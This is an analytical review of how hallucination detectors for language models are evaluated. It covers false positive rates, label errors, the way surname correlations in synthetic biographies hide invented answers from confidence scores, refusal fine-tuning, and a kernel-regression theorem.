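Some off-the-shelf detectors use thresholds that give a high FPR. *HalluDetect* (2025) tested two of them, LettuceDetect and HHEM-2.1, on a chatbot for legal questions. LettuceDetect caught 97 percent of hallucinations with 31 percent precision, and HHEM-2.1 caught 98 percent with 28 percent precision. Precision was low partly because they flagged harmless suggestions and common-sense remarks. LettuceDetect raised about 2.2 false flags for every hallucination in the test, so its FPR could have been 5 percent or less only if there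 were at least 44 factual items for each hallucinated one.

*MAM-AI* (2026) describes the same problem with Lynx-70B, a trained detector, in a test of a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. Lynx flagged refusals and incomplete answers as hallucinations, and its precision was between 36 and 57 percent. The researchers therefore had GPT-5 recheck every flagged answer to separate out the real hallucinations.

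A strong language model can also work well as a detector on its own, as Claude Opus 4.7 did in the peer review test by Lin and colleagues. However, Claude could check each review against the paper, and a detector for claims about birthdays or birthplaces often has no document to check against.

Small judges are less impressive, even with a source text. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues, 2026) compares nine judges of 4 to 9 billion parameters with probes on small Qwen3 models that read the source and the answer. The probe on the 4-billion-parameter model beat the best judge on two of three benchmarks. The comparison uses F1, which combines precision and TPR at one threshold, so it doesn't show which detector would be better at 5 percent FPR.

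### How rarely papers fix the FPR

Of eighteen papers from 2025 and 2026 that measure hallucination detectors, only four give the TPR at a fixed FPR. The eighteen are not a random sample of the field. Wang and colleagues use an FPR of 5 percent, while Li and colleagues and the work on hallucinated entities use 10 percent. *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan et al., 2026) uses 30 percent.

AUROC is the main or only detection measure in five of the others, including *HARP* (2025) and *OpenHalDet*, a benchmark of 16 detection methods. Six more combine AUROC with another measure. For example, *Verify when Uncertain* (2025) adds a measure for systems that refuse to answer the riskiest questions, and *D²HScore* (2025) adds the FPR at 95 percent TPR. The remaining three give results at one threshold per detector.

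AUROC doesn't reliably predict how useful a detector will be. *SIRIN* (2026) used the same kind of probe with three systems that give a language model long-term memory. The probe separated hallucinated from supported answers best on Mem0, but its AUROC did not predict how much accuracy the system would gain from acting on the probe's scores.

Some tests are also too small to measure detection at 5 percent FPR. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) compares four detectors on 200 trivia questions, of which one small model answered 12 correctly and another 5. With so few correct answers, a 5 percent FPR limit allows no false positives. Even the AUROCs are too uncertain to rank the detectors. Simple word overlap has the highest AUROC for one model (0.836) and semantic entropy for the other (0.892), but neither lead is statistically significant.

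### A detector with a limit of 30 percent

The detector in *The Detectability Gap* works on LLaDA, a diffusion language model. Such a model starts with a masked answer and fills in the tokens over many steps (128 here) rather than writing from left to right. The detector computes 36 features at 31 points along the way, including how far repeated answers agree and how confident the model is when it settles on a token. A logistic regression combines these features into a score, often early enough to warn the user before the answer is complete.

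| Questions | AUROC | TPR at 30 percent FPR | Predicted TPR at 5 percent FPR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 0.73 | 66 | 22 |
| HotpotQA | 0.75 | 69 | 24 |
| PopQA | 0.90 | 88 | 57 |

With the constant for 30 percent FPR, the formula predicts TPRs of 63, 67 and 90 percent, which are close to the measured values, but the last column is still an extrapolation.

LLaDA hallucinated on half of the TriviaQA questions, so about 69 percent of the flags would be correct. If it had hallucinated on only 5 percent of them, the same TPR and FPR would make only 10 percent of the flags correct. Darshan and colleagues write that the 30 percent limit needs checking against the consequences of unnecessary warnings.

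TPR also differs greatly between two kinds of hallucination. When a model is asked the same question three times, a hallucination is a "Ghost" if most of the answers give the same wrong response, and "Flickering" otherwise. In one Ghost, LLaDA answered all three times that Masahito Noto plays baseball, when his sport is football. On TriviaQA, the detector catches 92 percent of Flickering hallucinations but only 58 percent of Ghosts.

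The difference is even larger for a detector that uses only disagreement between the answers. Across four models and three question sets, its AUROC is 0.80 to 0.96 for Flickering hallucinations and 0.34 to 0.55 for Ghosts. This comparison is partly circular, because disagreement also defines the two groups. Darshan and colleagues therefore repeated the test with measures of how much the wording and meaning of whole responses vary. The AUROC gap shrank to between 0.08 and 0.29, but Ghosts were still harder to detect in all twelve combinations of model and question set.

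The mix of the two kinds can change a detector's results a lot. On TriviaQA, 77 percent of LLaDA's hallucinations are Ghosts, compared with 30 percent for Dream, another diffusion model. The disagreement score has an AUROC of 0.61 for LLaDA. If LLaDA had Dream's mix, with the same AUROC for each kind, the overall figure would be 0.82. (The share of Ghosts depends on the rule for deciding that two answers are the same. With a stricter rule, it falls from 77 to 44 percent for LLaDA.)

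### Wrong labels and easy tests

Label errors can distort the measured TPR even when the FPR is properly fixed. Suppose a detector ranks every hallucination above every factual answer, but 10 percent of the answers labelled factual are really hallucinations. If these mislabelled answers score like the other hallucinations, a threshold that limits the measured FPR to 5 percent flags only half of them, and only half of the labelled hallucinations. The measured TPR is then 50 percent. The AUROC drops only from 1 to 0.95, so TPR at a low FPR is much more sensitive to this kind of error.

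*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) shows how much labels matter in practice. Many studies use the same kind of label as Li and colleagues, based on ROUGE-L with a cut-off of 0.3. The paper compares these labels with those of GPT-4o-mini, which judged whether the answers were correct. For 200 answers, the researchers also had three people do the labelling. Only 40 percent of the answers that ROUGE labelled hallucinated were wrong according to the people, compared with 74 percent for GPT-4o-mini. (The sample deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so both error rates are probably lower in general.)

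With the new labels, the AUROC of perplexity for Mistral-7B on NQ-Open, a set of real search queries, falls from 0.852 to 0.584. This is a drop of 26.8 points, or 31 percent of the original AUROC. The 45.9 percent drop reported in the paper is the difference divided by the lower AUROC. By the formula, the TPR at 5 percent FPR would fall from 43 to 9 percent.

The size of the drop depends on the detector and the model:

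| Score | Model | AUROC with ROUGE labels | AUROC with GPT-4o-mini labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity | Mistral-7B | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| EigenScore | Mistral-7B | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Semantic entropy | Mistral-7B | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Hidden score | Mistral-7B | 0.628 | 0.508 |
| Perplexity | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.709 | 0.700 |
| EigenScore | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.816 | 0.686 |
| Semantic entropy | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.778 | 0.742 |
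| Hidden score | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.511 | 0.515 |

All rows are for NQ-Open. Semantic entropy holds up best. The hidden score is close to chance for both models with the better labels. It does little better on the other two question sets, except with Mistral on TriviaQA, where its AUROC is 0.606.

Answer length is part of the explanation. A correct answer in a long sentence shares only a small fraction of its words with a two-word reference, so ROUGE may label it hallucinated. A score that rises or falls with length will then seem to detect hallucinations. When the prompt included five examples of short answers, the two kinds of label agreed better, although perplexity with Mistral still lost a fifth of its AUROC on average. *The Illusion of Progress* also found that simple measures such as the mean and standard deviation of answer length often perform as well as semantic entropy and other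 complex detectors.

Correct labels don't solve this if factual and hallucinated answers come from different sources. *MULTIHALUDET* (Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi, 2026) reports an AUROC of about 98 percent for a trained detector, and the formula predicts a TPR of about 90 percent from that AUROC. In the paper's TriviaQA test, however, the factual answers are the dataset's reference answers, and the hallucinated ones are wrong answers from Gemma-2-2B, a small model. A classifier could do well by learning to tell the style of the reference answers from Gemma's.

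A simple check for such clues is to train a classifier on the answers alone. Volodichev and colleagues did this for HaluBench, a benchmark where detectors must decide whether a source text supports an answer. Their classifier used only word frequencies in the answer and reached an AUROC of 0.84. They filtered the benchmark before using it to compare detectors.

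## A controlled experiment on training and data correlation

With natural questions, researchers seldom know what a model's training data contained about each fact, so they can't easily tell why a detector misses a particular hallucination. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing people and training models on their biographies. They varied how strongly a person's surname predicted facts such as birthplace. As the correlation grew stronger, all the detectors they tested got worse. Models trained to answer "I don't know" about unknown people also did so less often.

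### The invented people

The design follows *Physics of Language Models*, a series by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li that uses synthetic data to study how models store knowledge. Wang and colleagues generated profiles of 20,000 fictional people, each with a first, middle and last name and six attributes: date of birth, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city.

The pretraining text covers the first 10,000 people and never mentions the other 10,000. It consists of 500,000 short biographies, made by filling 50 templates with each person's details. The first 5,000 people also appear in the fine-tuning data, which teaches the model to answer questions. This data has 30 questions with answers for each person, or 150,000 in total.

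A fixed list pairs each surname with a value of an attribute, in imitation of real patterns such as the link between surnames ending in "kov" and Russian birthplaces. Each person gets the value on the list with probability ρ. Otherwise the value is a random pick from all the possible ones, with equal chances. A random pick sometimes agrees with the list by luck, so with K possible values the expected share of people who fit the list is

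ρ + (1 − ρ)/K

The surname provides no information about the attribute at ρ = 0 and fully determines it at ρ = 1. The biographies contain no errors at any value of ρ, so false training data can't explain the models' mistakes.

### One person at two correlation strengths

Take Ada Lowell from the earlier example and give her the middle name Mary. Suppose that there are 100 possible birth cities, that the list pairs Lowell with Leeds, and that the training data includes Ada Mary Lowell but no Ada Ruth Lowell. (The names and the number of cities are invented.)

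At ρ = 0, Ada Mary's birth city is a random pick, say Norwich. Other Lowells were born in many different cities, so a model can reliably get her birthplace right only by memorizing it. The model has no information that points to Ada Ruth's birth city. If it has learned the frequencies exactly, it gives each city a probability of 1 percent.

At ρ = 0.9, about 90 percent of Lowells come from Leeds. For Ada Ruth, the same model would assign a probability of 0.901 to Leeds and 0.001 to each of the other cities.

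| | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of the likeliest city for Ada Ruth | 0.01 | 0.901 |
| −log p of that city | 4.61 | 0.10 |
| Entropy over the cities | 4.61 | 0.78 |
| −log p of Ada Mary's city, if the model gives it 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The invented answer for Ada Ruth still has a higher −log p than the memorized one for Ada Mary, but the gap has shrunk from 4.6 to 0.09. Small differences in how well the model has memorized each person could easily hide a gap of that size. Repeating the question would also help less, because ten samples would nearly all name different cities at ρ = 0, but at ρ = 0.9 there is a 35 percent chance that all ten would name Leeds.

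Known people who don't fit the list are also a problem at a low FPR. With ρ = 0.9 and 2,000 known people in the test, about 198 would be exceptions, such as an Ada Mary born in Norwich. The model has to remember Norwich although her surname points to Leeds. If it gives Norwich a probability of 0.80, the −log p is 0.22, higher than the 0.10 for Ada Ruth. A 5 percent FPR allows 100 false positives, and the detector would reach that limit on exceptions alone before it flagged any invented answers. If all exceptions get 0.80, all other known people get 0.99, and the model always outputs its most likely city, perplexity has an AUROC of 0.90 but a TPR of zero at 5 percent FPR.

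This is an idealized calculation, not a result from the experiment.

### The two training routes

Wang and colleagues put the invented facts into models in two ways. The first was to train models from scratch on only the synthetic data, using an architecture like that of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Pretraining went through the biographies four times, for a total of about 200 texts on each known person. Fine-tuning went through the questions once.

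The other way was to add the facts to SmolLM2-1.7B, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters. The researchers started from an intermediate checkpoint, a version saved partway through the model's original training on ordinary text. They continued pretraining it on a mixture of the biographies and FineWeb, a large collection of web text, and then fine-tuned it on questions about the invented people. The biographies were less uniform here because another model, Qwen-2.5-3B, had rewritten them in more natural prose.

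The tests ask for birthplaces in both cases, but they use different people:

| | GPT-2-like models | SmolLM2-1.7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | Untrained | Partly trained on natural text |
| New training text | Biographies from templates | Rewritten biographies and web text |
| People in the fine-tuning questions | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Known people in the test | 2,000 from the pretraining data | 2,000 from the fine-tuning data |
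| Unknown people in the test | The same 2,000 with new middle names | 2,000 random new people |

A test with altered middle names matches the two groups closely. For every Ada Mary Lowell there is an Ada Ruth Lowell, so a detector can't use rare surnames or unusual first names to tell the groups apart. But a model can confuse the two and confidently give Ada Mary's birthplace as Ada Ruth's. Random new people seldom have such a close namesake in the training data.

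The known people are probably easier for SmolLM2 than for the GPT-2-like models, because its fine-tuning included questions about all of them. The GPT-2-like models' fine-tuning questions covered only half of the people in the pretraining data. Unless all 2,000 test people came from that half, those models were tested on some people who had appeared only in biographies during training.

### Detection as the correlation gets stronger

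Wang and colleagues tested five detection methods on both routes: perplexity, logit entropy, window entropy, the attention score and a linear probe. The AUROC of all five falls as ρ rises. Some do well at ρ = 0, but AUROC drops sharply by ρ = 0.9. Accuracy and TPR at 5 percent FPR also decline on both routes.

The paper presents these results as curves and describes them in words, so they are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

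The three measures wouldn't fall at the same rate. The formula from the previous section gives the TPR for any AUROC, and its assumptions also give the best possible accuracy in a balanced test. These are calculated values, not readings from the curves:

| AUROC | Best accuracy | TPR at 5 percent FPR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 88 | 75 |
| 0.75 | 68 | 24 |
| 0.60 | 57 | 10 |

Between the top two rows, accuracy falls by less than a quarter, while the TPR falls by two thirds. A correlation that moderately reduces accuracy could therefore make a detector useless to an operator who can accept few false alarms.

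Wang and colleagues also write that most methods fail to keep "reasonable precision" at high ρ. They are probably using "precision" loosely, since even for the detector in the bottom row, two thirds of flags would be correct in a balanced test.

The linear probe's decline is the most informative of the five. The two entropies and perplexity must fail when the model's confidence is the same for invented and memorized birthplaces, but a probe could still succeed if the activations differed between the two. Its decline suggests that this difference also shrinks, or at least becomes harder to find.

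The strength of that evidence depends on how the researchers chose the probe's layer, which the paper describes in two different ways. If they chose the best layer separately at each ρ, the probe got worse even at its best layer. If they used layer 21 throughout, the difference might simply have become clearer in another layer. They also plot the AUROC of other layers for each ρ, so a reader can check whether this happened.

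The five methods in these plots do not include self-consistency or self-reported confidence. The calculation for Ada Ruth suggests that self-consistency would also decline, but this prediction assumes a model that matches the training frequencies exactly.

### Whether the models follow the surname

If the surname correlation causes the failures, models should answer more often with the city paired with the surname as ρ rises. Wang and colleagues asked about people who were not in the training data and counted how often the answer exactly matched that city. Matches become more frequent as ρ rises on both routes.

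For the GPT-2-like models, confusion between people who share a first name could also produce the rising curve. Suppose a model ignores the list but mistakes Ada Ruth for Ada Mary and gives Ada Mary's birthplace. At ρ = 0.9, about 90 percent of known people were born in the city on the list, so about 90 percent of these mistaken answers would match it, compared with hardly any at ρ = 0.

The SmolLM2 results are better evidence, since its unknown people are not altered versions of known ones. For the GPT-2-like models, the exceptions could distinguish between the two explanations. If Ada Mary was born in Norwich and the model gives Leeds as Ada Ruth's birthplace, it is relying on the surname. If it gives Norwich, it has probably confused the two women.

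A model can also base its answer on the surname without being confident in it. At ρ = 0.3, the idealized model would give Leeds a probability of 0.307 and each other city 0.007. If it always outputs the likeliest token, it answers Leeds for every unknown Lowell. If it samples, it answers Leeds only about 31 percent of the time. The −log p of Leeds is 1.18, far above the 0.01 for a well-memorized city, so perplexity could still detect the hallucination. A correlation may therefore determine which answer a model makes up even when it is far too weak to hide that answer from a detector.

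### Training a model to say "I don't know"

Refusal fine-tuning is meant to prevent hallucinations rather than detect them afterwards. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-like models with about 100 million to 1 billion parameters on data that included added questions about unseen people. These questions had the same format as the others, and the answer to each was "I don't know".

They then measured accuracy on questions about 5,000 known people who were held out of fine-tuning, and the refusal rate (the share of "I don't know" answers) on questions about 5,000 unknown people. Both are averages over the six attributes. The names of the unknown people follow the same distribution as those of the known people, so a model can't succeed by refusing whenever a name looks unusual.

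Accuracy and the refusal rate both fall as ρ rises, at every model size. The drop in refusals is unsurprising, because at ρ = 0.9 the surname suggests a plausible answer for everyone. The drop in accuracy is more surprising, because the surname should make the birthplaces of known people easier to get right. Even a model that no longer stores Ada Mary's birthplace could output Leeds and usually be correct.

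A more detailed experiment with one medium-sized model explains the drop in accuracy by counting wrong answers and refusals separately. When asked about people in its training data, the model nearly always answers correctly or says "I don't know". Its accuracy drops because it refuses some of these questions.

We can therefore treat the model as its own detector, with a refusal as the flag. The TPR is the refusal rate for unknown people. The FPR is the refusal rate for known people, which is about 100 percent minus the accuracy. In a made-up example, suppose accuracy fell from 95 to 70 percent and the refusal rate for unknown people fell from 90 to 60 percent. The detector would go from a TPR of 90 percent at 5 percent FPR to 60 percent at 30 percent FPR.

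As the correlation gets stronger, the model refuses more often for known people and less often for unknown ones, so it gets worse at telling the two groups apart. A different threshold wouldn't fix this, because it would raise or lower refusals for both groups together. The detection results show the same failure, but this result doesn't depend on the choice of detection score.

The data split may contribute to the over-refusal. The fine-tuning data contains answers about 5,000 known people and refusals about unseen ones. The known people in the accuracy test are in neither group, so the model can recognize them only from pretraining. If it learns to answer only for names that appeared in questions, it will refuse questions about everyone else. The split can't be the whole explanation, because it is the same at ρ = 0, where accuracy is higher.

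Wang and colleagues conclude that refusal fine-tuning "fails to improve robustness" under these correlations. This overstates the results. A model with no refusal training would presumably answer almost every question about an unknown person, so even a reduced refusal rate is an improvement. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that refusal training works less well as ρ rises and makes the model refuse some questions it should answer.

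### How far refusals carry over

In the detailed experiment, Wang and colleagues also tested whether learning to refuse one kind of question helps with the others. They trained six versions of the model, the first with refusal examples for one attribute, the second for two, and so on up to all six. They tested each version on every attribute separately, at correlation strengths from 0 to 0.9.

The refusals hardly carried over to attributes without refusal examples. A model that has learned to say "I don't know" about a stranger's birthplace may still invent the same stranger's employer. The versions with fewer kinds of refusal examples also didn't lose accuracy on the other attributes. The limited carryover doesn't affect the main results, which come from training with refusal examples for all six attributes, but someone training a model for general use can't list every kind of question in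 advance.

Refusal examples always made up 12 percent of the mixture. If that is a percentage of examples and the other 88 percent are the 150,000 ordinary questions, there were about 20,000 refusal examples. All of them concerned the same attribute when only one was used, but with six attributes, each had about 3,400. The refusal rate is therefore higher for an attribute when all the refusal examples concern it.

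The experiment also varied whether the refusal examples for different attributes mentioned the same unseen people or different ones. Using different people, which gives the model more names to store, had more effect than using the same people, but there was still no sign of refusals carrying over.

The 12 percent share probably affects where a model falls on the ROC curve, since a model trained on more refusal examples should refuse more people of both kinds. Varying the share at each ρ would give several operating points, and the highest TPR among those with an FPR of at most 5 percent could be compared directly with the TPR of perplexity or the probe. One share gives only one point, and its FPR may be far above 5 percent.

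### Model size

In their abstract on the website of ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, Wang and colleagues call these hallucinations "immune to model scaling". In the refusal experiments, larger models showed the same decline as smaller ones. The largest has 32 layers and about 1.06 billion parameters, about ten times as many parameters as the smallest.

There was no obvious reason for larger models to do better. The pretraining data contains 60,000 facts, six for each of the 10,000 known people. Even a model with 100 million parameters has more than 1,600 parameters per fact, so the smaller models probably had enough capacity. Extra capacity can help a model store facts it has read, but it doesn't provide information about people who never appeared in the data. The result is therefore consistent with the correlation itself causing the failure, but it provides little evidence about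 models that have far more facts to store than they can hold.

SmolLM2-1.7B is larger still, and its detection results go in the same direction. But Wang and colleagues changed too many other things for this model to isolate the effect of size. All of these models are far smaller than current commercial ones, which is one reason the paper includes a separate study with natural questions from SimpleQA.

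### A correlation in the style of the question

Fine-tuning can also introduce a correlation through the way questions are worded. Scientific writing tends to be short and formal, for example, while literary writing tends to be narrative, so a model might learn to respond to a question's style instead of its content.

Wang and colleagues imitated this by tying a fixed question template to an additional attribute, the person's profession. In the fine-tuning data, questions about the profession use that template with probability ρ_style and a random one otherwise. The model and training settings are the same as in the main experiments.

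Without the correlation, perplexity has an AUROC of about 1.0, one of the few values the paper states in its text. A detector with an AUROC this high must also have a high TPR at a low FPR. If the AUROC is 0.99, for example, the TPR at 5 percent FPR must be at least 80 percent. With a lower TPR there, the AUROC would be below 0.99 even if the TPR were 100 percent at every higher FPR. As ρ_style rises, the AUROC of perplexity falls sharply, and most other detectors also get worse.

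The cause is less clear than with surnames, because the paper's description fits two readings. If the template correlates with a particular profession, such as "doctor", the model can guess the answer from the wording, as it can from a surname. If the template only correlates with questions about professions in general, it gives no clue to which profession is right, and it's hard to see why the model would become confident about unknown people.

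For refusal fine-tuning, they applied the correlation only to questions about unknown people and used all templates equally for known people. Both accuracy and the refusal rate fell again, which could happen if the model relied on the template. Suppose there are 20 templates, ρ_style is 0.9, and 12 percent of the training questions are answered with refusals, as in the detailed experiment above. Then "I don't know" is the answer to 71 percent of the questions in the fixed template, but to only 1.3 percent of those in other templates. A model that relies on the template would refuse questions about known people in the fixed template and answer questions about unknown people in any other template. On a test that uses all templates equally, this would lower both accuracy and the refusal rate.

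This result matters for operators because, although few can change a model's pretraining data, many fine-tune models on their own examples. If they write all their "I don't know" examples in one style, the model may learn the style.

### What the labels measure

In the detection tests, every answer about a known person counts as factual, and every answer about an unknown person counts as hallucinated. This makes the tests a kind of membership inference, since the detector has to work out whether the model was trained on data about the person.

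Answers about known people count as factual even when they are wrong. If Ada Mary was born in Norwich but the model says Leeds, a good detector might give the answer a high score, and the test would record a false positive. Only 100 such false positives among the 2,000 known people would use up the 5 percent limit. In the refusal experiment, models gave almost no wrong answers about known people, but they could say "I don't know" when they were unsure. The models in the detection tests had no refusal training, so they might have answered wrongly in some cases where the other models refused.

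Every answer about an unknown person is labeled a hallucination, however good the guess. Suppose a new Lowell did exist at ρ = 0.9, and the same procedure had chosen her birthplace. "Leeds" would then be right about nine times in ten. If the label depended on correctness, only about 198 of the 2,000 answers about unknown people would be hallucinations. The base rate of hallucinations in the whole test would fall from 50 to about 5 percent, assuming the model gets all the known people right.

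The remaining hallucinations would be very hard to detect. A detector might still recognize that the model was guessing, but nothing in the model's training distinguishes the Lowells for whom the guess is right from those for whom it is wrong. Strong correlation makes guesses more often true but also harder to recognize as guesses, so whether it makes the problem larger or smaller depends partly on the definition of hallucination.

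Other research suggests that a membership label may even favour the probe. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* reports that a model's hidden states mainly reflect whether it is recalling something it learned, not whether its output is true. It also reports that the hidden states for hallucinations caused by spurious associations largely overlap with those for correct answers, which is consistent with the probe's decline here.

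### Other limits of the design

The detection tests use only questions about birthplaces, although each person has six attributes. This probably makes detection easier than in ordinary use, since the attention score did much worse when Yeats and colleagues mixed several kinds of question. The results at ρ = 0 may therefore overstate how well the detectors work. Results might also differ for dates of birth, since a date takes several tokens and has many more possible values than a city.

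Each value of ρ requires its own training data and therefore its own model, so a difference between two models could be due to randomness in training. Randomness is much less likely to explain a consistent decline over several values of ρ in two very different kinds of model.

The comparison between the routes is weaker than the comparison between values of ρ. If a detector does better on SmolLM2 than on a GPT-2-like model at the same ρ, the reason could be SmolLM2's earlier training on natural text, but it could equally be the size of the model, the rewritten biographies, the additional fine-tuning questions or the choice of test people. Running both tests on both kinds of model would remove the difference in test people. Fine-tuning the GPT-2-like models on all 10,000 known people would remove the difference in fine-tuning questions. Neither change would need new pretraining data.

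## Why correlation hides hallucinations from confidence scores

A confidence score can catch a hallucination only if the model is less confident in it than in most factual answers. When the training data contains a strong correlation, the model may be about as confident in an invented answer as in a memorized one. Wang and colleagues prove this for a simplified kind of model, but their theorem concerns unsupported answers rather than false ones and covers only some thresholds.

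### Hidden and visible hallucinations

Suppose that a share s of hallucinations get exactly the same range of scores as factual answers, and that the detector handles the rest as well as before. Let T₀ be its TPR at 5 percent FPR for the rest, and A₀ its AUROC. Then

TPR = (1 − s)·T₀ + 0.05·s

AUROC = (1 − s)·A₀ + 0.5·s

The threshold depends only on the factual answers, so it doesn't change with s. The detector flags 5 percent of the factual answers, and therefore also 5 percent of the hallucinations that look like them. Each of these hallucinations is as likely to score above a randomly chosen factual answer as below it.

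The table assumes a T₀ of 90 percent and an A₀ of 0.98, the corresponding AUROC if the scores are normally distributed. The table illustrates the arithmetic and is not a finding.

| Share hidden (s) | TPR at 5 percent FPR | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 90 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 47.5 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 13.5 | 0.55 |

Correlation could also lower the scores of all hallucinations a little instead of hiding some of them completely. By the earlier formula for normal distributions, an AUROC of 0.74 would then mean a TPR of only 23 percent, about half the value in the table. A falling AUROC doesn't show which has happened.

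The Ghosts that Darshan and colleagues found resemble the hidden share in this calculation, since a detector based on disagreement ranked them at about chance or worse. The calculation for Ada Ruth Lowell illustrates the other kind, because a ρ of 0.9 moved the scores of all unknown people closer to those of known people.

### Questions as points on a sphere

In the theoretical model, each question is a point on a sphere, usually in many dimensions, and each answer is a label of +1 or −1. The setup has four steps:

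1. Pick N training points at random from the sphere.
2. Give each one a label. In one region, 99 percent of labels are +1, and in another, 99 percent are −1. Everywhere else the label is a coin toss. (Thin strips between the regions keep the average label from jumping.)
3. Fit a function f to the training points and their labels.
4. For any point x, take the sign of f(x) as the model's answer and its size, |f(x)|, as the model's confidence. If the confidence is below a threshold τ, flag the answer as a hallucination.

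A surname that nearly always goes with one city corresponds to a predictable region, where the average label has magnitude 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. A surname that gives no clue about the city corresponds to the coin-toss region, where the average label is 0.

Here, ρ is the share of the sphere that the predictable regions cover. In the experiment with invented people, it was the strength of the correlation. That strength stays at 99 percent here.

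The function f comes from kernel regression, which predicts the label of a new point from a weighted sum of the training labels. The weights depend on a kernel, a function that measures how similar two points are. The method chooses the f that makes this quantity smallest:

(1/N) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λ‖f‖²

The first term is the average squared error on the training labels. The second is a penalty, weighted by λ, that is larger for functions that change sharply. If λ is zero, the method picks the smoothest function, as measured by the kernel, that passes through every training label.

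### What the regression memorizes and what it learns

The table gives the confidence that three versions of this method approach as the number of training points grows.

| Version | Training point, predictable | Training point, coin toss | New point, predictable | New point, coin toss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With a penalty | 0.98 | 0 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Vanishing bandwidth, no penalty | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
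| Benign overfitting | 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0 |

With a penalty, the regression learns the correlation and treats the coin tosses as noise. That noise includes facts that a language model should memorize, such as the birthplace of someone whose surname doesn't suggest it. A detector with a τ of 0.5 would flag every coin-toss point, whether or not it was in the training data. Its TPR and FPR would both be about 1 − ρ, which is no better than chance.

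(Wang and colleagues state this result for any λ above zero, but λ has to shrink as N grows. A function that is zero everywhere has an average squared error of 1, so the penalty on the best function can't exceed 1. If λ is 4 and every point has a similarity of 1 to itself, the confidence can never exceed 0.5, however much training data there is.)

The bandwidth is the distance over which the kernel treats points as similar. If it shrinks fast enough, each training point affects only its immediate surroundings. The function then reproduces every training label and is zero almost everywhere else. Any threshold τ between 0 and 1 separates training points from new ones perfectly, but the model can't answer any new question, even one whose answer is 99 percent predictable. Wang and colleagues compare this model to an associative memory.

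Benign overfitting combines memorizing with generalizing. The function passes through every training label, including the random ones, but returns to the average label a tiny distance away, so it looks like a smooth surface with very thin spikes. According to the theorem, this happens if the number of dimensions grows with the training data at a suitable rate, or if the kernel is an ordinary smooth one plus a small, very narrow spike.

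Under either condition, the theorem shows that for any τ below 0.98 and any small probability δ, the model's confidence at a new point in the predictable regions is at least τ with probability at least 1 − δ, if N is large enough. A detector with threshold τ passes all the training points and catches only new points in the coin-toss region. Its FPR is zero and its TPR is about 1 − ρ, or 10 percent when ρ is 0.9. This matches the earlier mixture with s = ρ, except that the detector catches none of the hidden hallucinations instead of 5 percent.

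Wang and colleagues also trained a multi-layer perceptron, a simple kind of neural network, on data of this type. They trained all the layers in one version and only the last layer in another. In both, the AUROC of the confidence score fell steadily as ρ rose.

### Unsupported answers and false answers

In the predictable regions, the model's confident guess about a new point is right 99 percent of the time. Every such guess still counts as a hallucination in the theorem, just as every answer about an unknown person did in Wang and colleagues' experiment. The detector's results therefore differ greatly depending on whether "hallucinated" means any guess about a new point or only a wrong one.

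Suppose there are 1,000 training points and 1,000 new ones, with ρ = 0.9 and τ = 0.5. Of the new points, 900 are predictable, and the model gets 891 right and 9 wrong. The other 100 are coin tosses, and it gets about 50 right and 50 wrong. The detector flags only those 100.

| | Hallucinated if unsupported | Hallucinated if false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hallucinated answers | 1,000 | 59 |
| Caught | 100 | 50 |
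| TPR | 10 | 85 |
| Factual answers | 1,000 | 1,941 |
| Wrongly flagged | 0 | 50 |
| FPR | 0 | 2.6 |

The same flags are nearly useless for finding unsupported answers but very good at finding false ones. This example gives users little reason to distrust confidence scores if they only care whether an answer is true.

Confidence scores miss the 9 errors in the predictable regions. They would miss many more if the correlations were weaker but still strong enough to make the model confident, which makes such correlations the worst for a user. If the correlations held 90 percent of the time instead of 99, the average label would have a magnitude of 0.8, so confidence would still be well above 0.5, but 90 of the 900 predictable answers would be wrong. The TPR for false answers would drop from 85 to 36 percent.

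### What the proof covers

According to the theorem, the bound holds for every point in the predictable regions, but the proof only covers most of them. The proof starts from the average squared difference between f and the average label, which shrinks as N grows. If e is the square root of this average, the average absolute difference is at most e. By Markov's inequality, no more than a share δ of points can have a difference of e/δ or more, since otherwise the average would be above e. For example, if e is 0.001 and δ is 5 percent, the difference is below 0.02 on at least 95 percent of the sphere, but the proof doesn't bound it at each point in the other 5 percent.

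This gap matters little for the conclusion, because the exceptional share can be as small as we like if N is large enough. (The proof for regression with a penalty does aim to bound every point at once.)

The limit on τ matters more. Training points have a confidence of exactly 1, while new points in the predictable regions approach 0.98. With enough training data, a threshold of 0.99 would pass every training point and flag nearly every new one. TPR at 5 percent FPR allows any threshold, so it would approach 100 percent in the same case where, by the theorem, detection fails.

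A gap of 0.02 is hard to use in practice, because the model's other errors have to be smaller than that. The small networks' AUROC fell as ρ rose, so they apparently didn't keep the two groups that far apart. The paper's text doesn't give the size of these networks or the amount of training data, so it's hard to tell how much of the decline would remain with larger networks or more data. The theorem rules out fixed thresholds below 0.98, but it doesn't put an upper limit on AUROC or TPR at 5 percent FPR.

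### From kernels to transformers

A known mathematical limit connects neural networks to kernel regression. If an infinitely wide network starts with outputs close to zero and trains on squared error until it fits all its training labels, its output matches that of kernel regression without a penalty. The kernel depends on the architecture and stays fixed during training. This limit also exists for transformers, and Wang and colleagues conclude that their theorem applies to transformers.

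Going from a fixed kernel to a language model is a big step. Language models have finite width, and pretraining minimizes the negative log probability of the next token instead of a squared error. The GPT-2-like models in the experiment made only four passes over their biographies. A fixed kernel determines in advance which questions count as similar, whereas a transformer's internal representations change as it learns.

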